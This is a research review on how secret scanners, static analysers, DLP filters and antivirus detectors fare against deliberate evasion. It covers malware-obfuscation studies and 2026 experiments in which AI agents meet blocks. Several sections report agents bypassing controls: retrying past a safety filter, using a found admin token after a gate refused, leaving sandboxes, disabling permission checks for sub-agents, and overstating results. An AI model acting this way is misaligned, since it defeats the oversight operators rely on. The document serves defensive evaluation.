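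The scoring is too strict about repaired code, where an alert counts as false even if it points to another real flaw, and too lenient about vulnerable code, where any alert in the right files counts as a success. Tang and colleagues examined the cases behind CodeQL's sharpest drops in performance and found that only 6 of the 39 alerts touched a line the repair had changed. They chose extreme cases, so the proportion may not hold generally, but CodeQL's true recall for these flaws is probably well below 20.7%.

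A clean report can also mean that the tool didn't analyse the code properly. Semgrep recorded parsing problems or time-outs in 79% of the cases, although every run reported success.

Smaller studies also find that the tools miss many flaws, though some find better precision. *QLCoder* (2025) found that its baseline, a July 2025 version of CodeQL, detected 20% of 130 known vulnerabilities with an average precision of 5.5%. Two rival tools, Snyk and SpotBugs, detected fewer. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) had people check samples of AI-written code, and 39% contained the type of flaw they were checked for. CodeQL found 34% of the flawed samples at 67% precision, while Semgrep found 54% at 52% precision. Flagging every sample would have given 39% precision, so both tools did better than chance.

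Flaws that build up over several changes are harder still to catch for tools that check each change by itself. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) ran Semgrep and another analyser, Bandit, on 15 such vulnerabilities. They caught 2 when checking one change at a time and 4 when checking all the code together.

Running several analysers together misses somewhat fewer vulnerabilities than running one. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), which reports on a benchmark from the security company Snyk, cites an older study of 192 real vulnerabilities. Single tools missed between 47% and 80% of them, and combinations missed between 30% and 69%. The combinations also flagged 15 percentage points more of the code's functions, which gives people more to check.

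It may be better to add a different kind of test. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) tested both kinds of tool on 112 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Static analysers found 40, and CodeQL alone found nearly all of those. Fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, found 43, including 33 that the static analysers missed. Together the two methods found 73, or 65%.

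### Data-loss prevention

Independent tests of complete DLP products are hard to find, and the closest recent evidence covers the kind of content detectors they use. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) tested four automatic detectors on 1,773 documents that people had already annotated, as part of an effort to remove personal data from a public collection of 400,000 scanned business documents. For documents containing a US Social Security number, recall was 97% for Presidio, 93% for Google DLP, 77% for Amazon Comprehend and 70% for Microsoft Azure's language service.

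Social Security numbers should be among the easiest items to detect because they have a fixed format. Larson and Leach were looking for eleven types of sensitive information, and none of the four tools could detect seven of them. The tools that recognised addresses could not tell a person's home address from their employer's. Larson and Leach judged the detectors unsuitable and relied on manual annotation instead.

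Their results don't apply directly to an office. The documents are mostly scans of old paper, so errors in reading the text may have caused some of the misses. A test of detectors also leaves out the policies, channels and overrides of a full DLP product. Azure's language service is a different product from Purview, so its 70% score doesn't apply to Purview.

Outside researchers have trouble testing these tools. According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), commercial data loss prevention (DLP) tools require either a cloud connection or expensive equipment with a proprietary licence. Two open-source alternatives, OpenDLP and MyDLP, have had no active maintenance since 2015 and 2016. Realistic test data is also scarce. *After the Breach* (2024) reports that companies keep records of their normal activity private, and that those records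 contain few real attacks. Researchers often simulate attacks instead, but these may not resemble real ones.

Vendors have the data, but their figures can't fill the gap. A vendor can ask customers which alerts were correct and calculate precision from the answers. To calculate recall, it would also need to know about the leaks that nobody noticed. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), a paper on rules for catching malicious email, gives this as the reason it reports mainly precision.

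Suppose a vendor truthfully reports 95% precision, meaning that 950 of its last 1,000 alerts were correct. If its customers had 1,000 leaks over that period, the product caught 95% of them, but if they had 10,000, it caught only 9.5%.

Tools also need to be measured because they can miss much of what they are listed as detecting. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) tested eight static analysis tools that together should have covered 70% of the types of weakness in a standard test suite, but they identified 34%. Nobody seems to have tested DLP products this way. Their customers also set their own policies and thresholds, so even a good result at one company would be little evidence of how well the product works at another.

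### Why fewer false alarms mean more misses

As with the DLP settings described earlier, stricter rules tend to miss more real cases, because some look much like harmless ones. For example, the refinements to CodeQL's rules in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) removed 82% of the false alarms that the researchers had reviewed, but also removed one of the eight correct findings in the full data set.

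Exceptions added to a security rule to reduce excessive alerts can outlast the reason for them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a rule that ignores everything in a folder. The maintainer left a note telling users to narrow the exception to the programs they use. Three and a half years later, anyone who installed the shared rule still got the broad exception.

A scanner that misses some secrets can still be the right choice if it raises fewer false alerts, because an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Basak and colleagues cite a 2021 survey at one company in which developers bypassed scanner warnings because so many were false. On SecretBench, Gitleaks found 88% of distinct secrets and GitHub's scanner found 36%. Developers using Gitleaks would therefore have to act on at least 41% of the secrets it found to match developers who acted on every secret GitHub's scanner found.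 That might be difficult, because more than half of Gitleaks's nearly 46,000 alerts were false.

Honest users also don't change their behaviour to exploit what a tool misses. A programmer who leaks a key that the scanner doesn't recognise is unlikely to notice, let alone leak more keys of that type as a result. The company can therefore estimate which mistakes are common, write rules for those, and accept that it will miss some of the rest.

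### What changes when the opponent reacts

Recall on a benchmark is an average over the forms in which secrets or flaws happen to appear. If form *k* makes up a share *wₖ* of the real cases, and the tool detects a fraction *dₖ* of them, then

recall = Σ *wₖ* *dₖ*

How often each form of accidental mistake occurs depends on people's habits, which change slowly and not in response to the tool. An evasive agent may have some choice over the form its actions take, and it can shift towards the forms the tool detects worst. Recall could then fall a long way even though the tool hasn't changed.

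In one of Mishra's comparisons, Gitleaks had a recall of 80%. It caught every sample of eight types of key and no sample of the other two, so detection depended on the type. The service that issues a key determines its type, so an agent can't simply pick one that the scanner misses. But if detection is equally all-or-nothing across the forms that an agent can choose, an agent that gets past the tool once may be able to reuse the same form for the rest of the task. Mishra did not test encoded or disguised keys, but suspected that such tests would expose more faults.

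A tool's detection rate for accidents is roughly the upper limit on its rate against a capable evader. An agent that made no special effort to hide would escape detection about as often as a careless person does, and a competent effort should improve its chances unless the effort itself attracts attention. For a scanner that finds only 36% of accidental leaks, that limit is already low. The 97% for Social Security numbers is a much better baseline, but it doesn't show how far detection would fall if somebody were trying to avoid it.

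In all of these benchmarks, the tool scans fixed material once and the test ends with the alert, so whoever wrote the code or document never gets a second attempt. A blocked agent might give up, ask a person for help or try something else, and a company can't predict which from the tool's precision and recall.

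## What malware and hidden-flaw research shows about deliberate evasion

Malware is software written to do harm, such as viruses and ransomware. When an antivirus product catches a piece of malware, the malware's author can change it and try again. Antivirus companies have faced such opponents for decades, so malware research is the longest record of how well detection works when the other side adapts. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha described the field as a game between people who disguise malicious code and researchers who try to undo the disguise.

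Detection can be static, which means analyzing code without running it, or dynamic, which means running the program, often in a sealed-off environment, and watching what it does. Academic experiments have mostly tested static detection, the kind most similar to secret scanners and the content checks in DLP.

### Disguised worms

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes an early test of four commercial antivirus scanners on three worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Each scanner recognised all three worms in their original form. The researchers then ran the worms through a tool that rewrote the code without changing what it did, checked that the worms still worked, and scanned them again. Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three. McAfee and AntiVir each caught two, because they recognised parts of the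 files that the tool had not changed.

The scanners' correct detections fell from twelve to four, which wasn't very surprising because they mostly looked for known sequences of bytes. Moser and colleagues also tested a research detector that was supposed to be much harder to fool. It looked for code that would copy the program's own file to another place on the computer, whatever the exact instructions. Like the scanners, it had recognised the three original worms, but it missed all three disguised ones. It had to work out the program's behaviour by reading the code, and the disguise made the code too hard to read.

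On ordinary Linux programs, the tool more than tripled the size of the code on average and slowed demanding programs by about half. These drawbacks would hardly bother an attacker whose program runs on other people's computers. Moser and colleagues considered treating any heavily disguised program as suspicious, but this would cause false alarms because companies also disguise legitimate software to protect their intellectual property. They recommended adding dynamic analysis, because most disguises stop working once the program runs.

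A year later, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008), in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, made a similar point about taint tracking, which follows untrusted data through a program. They considered it quite robust for detecting attacks on benign software, but "riddled with several difficulties" when the software itself might be malicious. The same technique works less well when the program's author isn't cooperating, which is also the worry about using static analysis on code from an evasive agent.

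These experiments are old, and their detection rates can't be used to judge current antivirus products. But later researchers kept the basic design. They changed malware that a detector already caught, then counted how much of it the detector still caught.

### Automated evasion

By the late 2010s, many detectors relied on machine learning, which can recognise malware that nobody has catalogued. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) built a program to attack one such detector in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. The detector was trained on 100,000 files and caught about 90% of malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

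The attacking program could make up to ten changes to a malicious Windows file. After each change, it received only the detector's verdict on whether the file was malicious. It trained on four collections of malware, with a budget of 50,000 changes for each, and received a reward whenever a file evaded the detector. Anderson and colleagues then tested it on 200 new files from each collection and compared it with a program that made changes at random. They counted only files that the detector had initially flagged as malicious.

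| Type of malware | Evasion after practice | Evasion with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

Practice made almost no difference, and with 200 files per group, the gaps of one to three percentage points could easily be chance. Most of the success seems to have come from having ten tries at a detector with blind spots. This suggests that an AI agent may not need special training to get past a filter.

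The evasion rates are probably somewhat too high. Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the files from the mixed collection that had evaded detection, and only eight worked. If the same share of all the evasive files in that collection worked, the true rate would be about 19%.

The researchers also trained the detector on ransomware files that had previously evaded it, and evasion by new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. But they warned that the software they used to edit the files left recognisable traces, so the detector may have learned to spot that software. An attacker using a different editing tool might evade the retrained detector as often as before.

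The changes also worked against products the program had never practised on. VirusTotal is a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus products. The median file in the mixed collection originally set off 54 of its 65 products. That median fell to 26 after the practised program's changes and to 16 after random changes. VirusTotal doesn't run each vendor's full protection, so these figures exaggerate the drop a customer would see.

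Anderson and colleagues describe two earlier projects that did better, evading detectors of malicious PDF files 100% of the time. In one, the attackers could see the detector's numerical score for each file. In the other, they saw only its verdict, so hiding the score was not enough to protect the detector. In both projects, the attackers could automatically check that a changed file still worked as intended.

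A machine-learning detector classifies a program using a list of numbers that describe it. An attacker with access to the detector can calculate which numbers it would accept, but still has to build a working program that produces them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, complained that much of the research calculated the numbers without building the program. They set out four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the program must still do what it did before, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive any clean-up done before the detector reads the file.

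An evasive agent would have to meet much the same requirements. If it disguises a file to get past a DLP filter, the recipient must still be able to use the file.

Pierazzi and colleagues found that the requirements didn't protect the detectors they tested. They used 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, a well-known detector called DREBIN, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 90% and the hardened version caught 69%. The researchers then tried to disguise each app that the detector had caught. Every app they successfully rebuilt got past both detectors, usually after less than 100 seconds. This result excludes apps on which their software crashed, and it assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector. Still, the hardened version detected 21 percentage points less ordinary malware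 and was no better at stopping this attack. The attackers had to make more changes to get past it, but those changes were easy to make.

### What the evasion competitions measured

Between 2019 and 2021, security companies ran public competitions in which entrants altered real malware to get it past machine-learning detectors. In the first, entrants received 50 malicious files and three detectors that they could inspect and query without limit on their own computers, according to a research group at the Brazilian university UFPR. Vumetric's *Microsoft Sponsors 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* (2020) reported that many entrants got past all three detectors at once.

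The organisers made the second competition harder by keeping two of the three detectors secret. About 60 people registered, but only five got a working file past even one detector, according to *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* by CUJO AI, a security company that helped run the event. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning defence, which combined several kinds of detector. It also kept a record of earlier submissions so that it could detect someone sending in one slight variation after another.

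A 2020 rule change gave the prize in a tie to the entrant who had used the fewest scans. CUJO AI wrote that people then submitted files much more slowly and seemed cautious. A small penalty for each scan was enough to change their behavior, even though they had nothing more than a prize to lose.

The same competition showed why a disguised program still has to work. For the last five days, a bug made the organisers' system accept files that crashed. When the organisers corrected the results, the apparent winner lost first place.

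CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that the third competition drew almost 90,000 malware submissions designed to evade six detectors, each with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The best detectors were fooled less than 0.2% of the time, but the leading contestants got between 25 and 32 files past all six. Even a 0.2% rate would mean 180 evasions in 90,000 submissions. The low average includes a very large number of weak attempts, so it is a poor measure of how a detector does against the best attacker.

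Using six detectors didn't help much against that attacker either. The winning team scored 196 evasions, with one counted for each detector a file got past. If that team was among those that got at least 25 files past all six, those files accounted for at least 150 of its evasions. That is roughly what you would expect if the detectors shared blind spots, although contestants were presumably trying to beat all six, which would also raise the share.

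A separate contest challenged entrants to evade detectors of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Four entrants got a perfect score, and most contestants needed an average of five to eight queries per success. CUJO AI built the detectors for the competition, so they may have been weaker than commercial ones.

### Evasive files in the wild

Competition entrants work on files that the organisers choose. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) instead collected malware that had evaded real products. They selected 6,315 files sent to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024 that none of its roughly 70 products had flagged at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again 30 or more days later, at least five unrelated products flagged each one.

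Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. They then tested it on the evasive files and on malware from families (groups of related programs) absent from its training data. Each time, they mixed the malware with the same 303,000 harmless files.

| Malware in the test | Number of malicious files | Share of files tested | Score (PR AUC) |
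|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| From new families | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Missed by every product at first | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

The score summarises precision and recall at every possible setting of the detector. A perfect detector scores 1, while one that guesses scores the share of tested files that are malicious. Part of the fall from 0.997 to 0.572 therefore comes from malware being much rarer in the second test. But malware was even rarer in the test on new families, and the detector still scored 0.899, so the evasive files were much harder to recognise than files that were merely new.

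Nobody knows how many of the 6,315 files were written by people who tested them against antivirus products, and some may have escaped detection by luck. The labels are a more serious problem, because Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious only if enough products eventually flagged it, and as harmless if no product did. Malware that still fooled every product at the second scan would therefore be labeled harmless, so the detector's score against the most successful evaders could be worse than 0.572.

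### Language models against endpoint protection

Large companies usually protect staff computers with endpoint detection and response software, which monitors running programs as well as files. It is harder to evade than a static detector. Until recently, evading it took skilled people a lot of time, but language models have begun to change that.

In 2025, Outflank trained a small language model to write malware that would get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a leading security product. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) reports that the model's programs could bypass the product. The success rate was about 8%, according to ITC.ua's *AI has learned to write malicious code that bypasses Microsoft Defender*, and the work took one engineer about three months and $1,500. Outflank calls itself a "highly skilled red team", as quoted in OODA Loop's *AI Malware Can Now Evade Microsoft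 Defender*. Clients pay it to attack them as a test, so it benefits if companies worry about their defences.

Whether 8% is high depends on whether the product's owner sees the failed attempts. If the owner sees them all, an attacker would on average set off 11 or 12 detections before the first success. But an attacker who tests on their own copy of the product can discard the failures and use only a program that works against the victim. If each program independently has an 8% chance of evading detection, a batch of 20 has an 81% chance of including at least one that does.

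Criminals have since done this kind of testing with AI agents. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen agents through a commercial coding assistant on a device inside a customer's network. According to Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents wrote malware and tested it on separate virtual machines, one with Sophos's endpoint protection, one with CrowdStrike's, and one with neither for comparison. The report's introduction also lists Windows Defender as a target. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 evasion techniques, with a human reviewing the results. The same attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

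The agents claimed nearly universal success in their own documentation. Sophos says the evidence did not fully support this, but it doesn't give a success rate. Since Sophos sells one of the products under attack, it has a commercial reason to doubt claims that the product failed. But agents sometimes overstate their results, and an attacker's notes are weak evidence. The best-supported finding is Sophos's estimate that the agents cut weeks of work to days.

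Sophos could examine this case only because the attacker left the whole setup on a device it could inspect. The company thinks AI assistance is more common than any vendor can document, because such assistance usually leaves no trace in the finished malware. We therefore can't estimate from the available cases how often language models help malware get past endpoint products.

In the older experiments, researchers had to work out in advance which changes a program could make. Language models can write new programs, read test results and revise their work. Detectors have also improved, so nobody can tell from these figures whether attackers are gaining overall. But attackers' low success rate protects a company less than it used to, because each attempt now takes so little effort.

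### Code that hides its flaws

Static analysis tools face a similar problem when the author of the code wants to deceive them. Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made components that other people publish. Attackers sometimes publish malicious packages or take over legitimate ones. Sophos describes how attackers compromised Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, and used it to spread malware that steals passwords and keys. It worries that coding agents will make such attacks more effective, because an agent can download a compromised package soon after its release without anybody reviewing what changed. These cases show that malicious code reaches developers, but Sophos doesn't report how much of it the scanners stop.

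The evidence about disguised flaws is better. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether language models could still find known flaws in code rewritten to be harder to understand. The study used 565 files in four programming languages, 19 ways of disguising code and 15 language models. A model succeeded if its list of flaws included one of the right type.

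Disguises sometimes raised detection rates and sometimes lowered them. DeepSeek-R1 identified the flaw in 29% of 143 C files without a disguise, 35% after one disguise, and only 5% after another. On a set of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), DeepSeek-V3's rate was 83% without a disguise and between 74% and 88% with one. Across the whole study, many individual results flipped, but the total numbers of successes and failures stayed about the same. The most effective disguise was a clear exception, hiding about 80% of the flaws that the models had previously found in C and C++ code.

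Li and colleagues suggest that some disguises help models detect flaws by removing misleading clues, such as a comment or a name that makes faulty code look safe. This is plausible, but some of the gains may be noise. The C++ set has only 84 files, so one extra detection raises the rate by more than a percentage point. If a model finds borderline flaws partly by luck, almost any rewriting of the code will change which ones it finds.

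The test also has gaps. Every file contained a flaw, so the study did not measure how often the models would raise false alarms on sound code, disguised or not. A model that listed several wrong flaws along with the right one got full credit. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the disguised versions. If it accidentally repaired a flaw, a model that correctly stopped reporting that flaw would be marked wrong.

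Larger models were generally more stable than small ones. Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex. These found more flaws than the plain models, but disguising the code still sometimes improved and sometimes reduced their detection. All of these models are now at least a year old, and current ones would probably find more of the flaws. It is less clear whether current models are also harder to fool, because in this study the models trained to reason step by step did better on the original code but were more sensitive to disguise.

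The mixed results are an obstacle for an evader, because disguising code without being able to test it might make the flaw easier to find. CUJO AI also got mixed results in 2020, when it ran ten malicious files and their disguised versions through VirusTotal. Average detection fell from 79% to 62%, but some products flagged a disguised file after missing the original.

### How well the comparison with agents holds

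The malware experiments suggest that scores on fixed samples overstate protection. In all of them, detectors that did very well on ordinary malware did worse on deliberately altered files. A secret scanner tested only on accidental leaks will probably also do worse against deliberate evasion. But evasion rates ranged from under 1% of competition submissions to all of the Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues rebuilt, depending on the detector, what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had. With results this varied, no single factor can convert a scanner's recall on accidental leaks into its recall against an evasive agent.

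Malware's behaviour has generally been harder to disguise than its code. Sophos describes LameHug, malware that got new commands from a language model on each computer it infected. This made static analysis much less useful, but the malware had to contact an AI service to get the commands, and that traffic became one of the few reliable ways to detect it. Sophos also says that attackers who use AI still have to move stolen data out through channels that defenders can observe.

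This lesson probably applies only partly to agents. Malware often does things that ordinary programs rarely do, such as encrypting every document on a computer. When an agent sends a customer file to the wrong place, the action may differ from its permitted daily work only in the file or the destination. A monitor would need information about the agent's task to detect the problem. The destination is still hard to disguise, unless the data goes through a permitted service.

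Adding layers hinders attackers most when the layers work in different ways. The winning defence of 2020 combined several approaches, and a substantial minority of the products on VirusTotal still detected Anderson and colleagues' disguised files. The six detectors of 2021, however, were all static machine-learning models, and the best teams evaded all six at once.

The biggest difference between malware authors and agents is that malware authors can practise without the defender learning anything from their failures. The criminal that Sophos caught had machines set aside for testing, and contestants in 2019 could try their files on their own computers before submitting them. An agent working inside a company usually can't copy the company's DLP system, so it may have to experiment on the real one, where every refusal can leave a record.

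That could give defenders a large advantage if a few refusals are enough to end the session. Most contestants who needed five to eight queries to get a phishing page through would have failed under a rule that stopped them at the third refusal. The advantage is smaller for tools that anyone can download, because an agent or its operator could know in advance how the tools respond.

When new malware gets past an antivirus product, the vendor can study it and protect everyone who hasn't encountered it yet. All of the evasive files that Joyce and colleagues collected eventually became detectable in this way. But an AI agent may need to leak a customer database only once, and updating the filter afterwards won't undo the leak. If many companies use the same agent, a report from the first one affected could still help the others.

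People who write malware also have different motives from AI agents. They want to evade detection, and many work at it full-time, whereas an agent that runs into a filter while preparing a report may have no interest in hiding. Malware research can suggest how well a filter would work against an agent that tries to get past it, but not how often agents try.

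## Experiments in which agents run into a block

In 2026, several groups gave agents tasks to do behind controls and recorded what the agents did when a control blocked them. These experiments provide some evidence of how often agents try to get past a control.

An agent whose request is blocked might send the same request again, find a permitted way to do the job, or try to get past the control. Only the last is evasion. People reading a log of refusals often can't tell evasion from repetition, because a lot of ordinary software automatically repeats failed requests.

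### Agents under a policy they were not told about

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public set of jobs that agents do through a command shell. Each model tried every task three times under each of three levels of restriction. At the loosest level, the agent had administrator rights and open internet access. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also made most of the file system read-only and limited internet access to about 205 domains, mostly sites that programmers use.

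Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they encountered it only through ordinary error messages, such as the standard web code for a refused request.

Under the strictest policy, agents ran into at least one block in 675 of 2,051 trials, about a third. The researchers left out another 1,153 trials because the records were cut short. Refused internet connections were the most common kind of block and the kind that agents ran into repeatedly.

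| Restriction | Trials with a denial | Total denials | Denials per affected trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Read-only files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

The policy made seven of the tasks impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% with no restrictions to 65.1% under the strictest policy. Agents gave up early in only 2.7% of runs under the strictest policy, up from 2.4% with no restrictions, while time-outs rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%.

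With the restrictions in place, Grok 4.5's success rate over all 89 tasks fell by only 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its average cost rose by 21%.

To find out where the extra cost came from, Davidovich and colleagues read 200 records of one model working on two tasks under the strictest policy. They attributed 97% of it to workarounds. For example, when the agent couldn't download a tool, it built it from source code or found substitute data. These workarounds used only what the policy allowed, and most companies would be happy for a blocked programmer to do the same, so a count of workarounds is a poor measure of evasion.

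### Why denial counts don't show intent

Ten refused connections in one trial don't necessarily show a determined effort to get out. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the refused connections went to a destination the policy had already refused in the same trial. That leaves about 2,000 first refusals, or roughly four destinations per affected trial.

Many of the repeats may not have been the agent's decision. Package installers usually retry failed downloads automatically, and the records don't show whether the agent or the installer made each attempt. Davidovich and colleagues found no repeats when the error looked final, as when an agent tried to write to a read-only disk. The average of 10.5 may therefore depend as much on the error message and the download software as on the agents.

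The counts also don't show which agents recognised that a security control caused the errors. They miss any agent that guesses the policy and avoids every forbidden action, because it leaves no denials. The experiment measured how much the policy reduced the work agents completed, and didn't test how well it would work as a security measure.

Automatic retries did get past one control. A safety filter on OpenAI's servers, separate from the experiment's policy, interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 trials over possible cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's agent software, Codex, automatically reconnected and tried again, and 25 of those trials ran to completion. Similar filters at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fired in 55 trials and ended all of them.

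The tasks were benchmark exercises, so many of these interruptions were probably false alarms. Still, the contrast is consistent with the earlier calculation about retries, although it could have arisen without any model deciding to evade the filter.

### A written rule and an enforced gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, looks more closely at what agents do when they can see a boundary. Many programming teams write a rules file, a page of instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Dhuri compared such a file with a gate, a filter that refuses any request on a fixed list.

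Dhuri built 20 small software projects, each containing one of four temptations:

- The approved service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's own credentials didn't work, and a more powerful set was lying around, along with a destructive shortcut.
- Planted text told the agent to send its access token to an unapproved address.
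- A project file recommended an invented software package that the job didn't need.

The gate covered the first three. The wider study included four agents, but the prepaid credit for one, Google's Gemini CLI, ran out before these tests. Dhuri switched off the permission prompts that normally make an agent ask before acting, so the results don't reflect any protection those prompts may offer.

With the gate in place, agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 complete runs. The gate blocked all 11 requests. All of them came from OpenCode, a coding agent running a DeepSeek model.

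| Agent | Runs with a forbidden request, gate on | Runs with a forbidden request, gate off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 15 |
| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 5 of 30 | 6 of 15 |

Three of the five attempts behind the gate were responses to the planted text, so those agents were hijacked rather than evasive. In a fourth run, the agent was refused on the approved route and then tried the forbidden older one, which would have bypassed the refusal. It stopped after the gate blocked it once.

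The fifth run is the clearest example of evasion. The agent sent seven forbidden requests to the destructive route and tried more than one credential, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. The refusals were labelled as coming from a gate, so the agent had good reason to know that a control was blocking it. In its final message, it openly described the attempts and mentioned that the rules file required a second person to confirm such an action.

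Leaving out the planted text, agents tried to get around a boundary in 2 of 60 gated runs, and kept trying in only one of them after the gate refused. With numbers this small, the true rates could be quite different. Even the 60 gated runs in which Claude Code and Codex made no attempt are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Dhuri can't say whether OpenCode's results come from the DeepSeek model or from the software around it. Testing the same model in another agent program would help separate the two.

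The experiment was meant to test whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour, but an error in the script that ran it spoiled the comparison. In the three tests that had a gate, every run with the rules file and every run with no file took place behind it. The only runs without the gate used a neutral file that contained no relevant rules. A forbidden request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused it in three of those 7.

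Attempts behind the gate were about as common without the rules file (3 of 45 runs) as with it (2 of 45). The one hint that the file helped came from OpenCode. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found. With the file, it tried to do so in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked that attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything, which seems right, especially since this was one of many comparisons.

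Other research suggests that written rules work better when they are enforced. Dhuri cites *ContextCov*, a project that turns the instructions in a rules file into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. A written rule therefore has some use, but a company that relies on it alone should expect a fair number of violations.

Rules files can also make an agent's work worse. Codex applied one line of Dhuri's file to parts of the programs that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and its score on hidden tests of the finished code fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading of the line was defensible.

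The gate's record was also perfect partly because Dhuri knew which requests to forbid and listed them in advance. This kind of gate can't stop a harmful request that isn't on its list, and a company with thousands of internal services will find the list much harder to write.

### Differences between models and prompts

Irregular tested a leak filter in a scenario where a user pressed for a password to be disclosed. In most runs the agents stopped when the filter blocked them, but in some they continued and got the password out. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs, so the rate at which agents got past the filter can't be calculated.

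Anthropic put its own models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the rates Anthropic published were 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the improvement.

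Mythos is available only to approved organisations, but anyone can use Fable, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Fable 5.2 has therefore probably improved in much the same way.

A twelvefold difference between two versions of one product is larger than most of the differences between security tools described so far. A company can therefore reduce its exposure considerably by changing models. But the rate measured on one model is a poor predictor of the rate on the next, and an update could raise the rate as easily as lower it.

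Prompts may matter even more. After its agents broke out of a test environment in July, OpenAI tested how instructions affected the behaviour. It found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under production prompts, the kind of instructions a model receives in real products. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the behaviour remains, because a 100-fold fall could take the rate from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%.

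Agents appear to get around blocks much less often in real work than in tests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal.

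This figure is hard to compare with the 3.1%. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one job. If each job took 200 completions and each completion had an independent 0.01% chance of including such behaviour, about 2% of jobs would include it. Most completions also don't involve a block, whereas Anthropic's test scenarios gave the model an opportunity to cross a boundary. The figure excludes any cases that monitoring missed.

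The number of evasion attempts a company faces depends on how often its agents meet a block and how often they then try to get past it. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 jobs a day, a third meet a block, and the agent tries to evade it in 3% of those. That would be about ten attempts a day, so an agent that rarely misbehaves could still test the company's controls quite often.

### Impossible tasks and urgent requests

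The choice of task strongly affects how often agents meet a block. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, agents met a block in 14% of trials when the benchmark's standard solution still worked under the policy, 52% when the task needed a different solution, and 68% when the policy made the task impossible. The average number of denials per trial rose from about one in the first group to ten in the last.

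Harder tasks might produce more failed attempts for other reasons, so these figures don't prove that impossibility makes agents more persistent. They do mean that an experimenter can raise or lower the number of denials by choosing different tasks. A company can also reduce the number without changing its agents, by giving them the access their jobs require.

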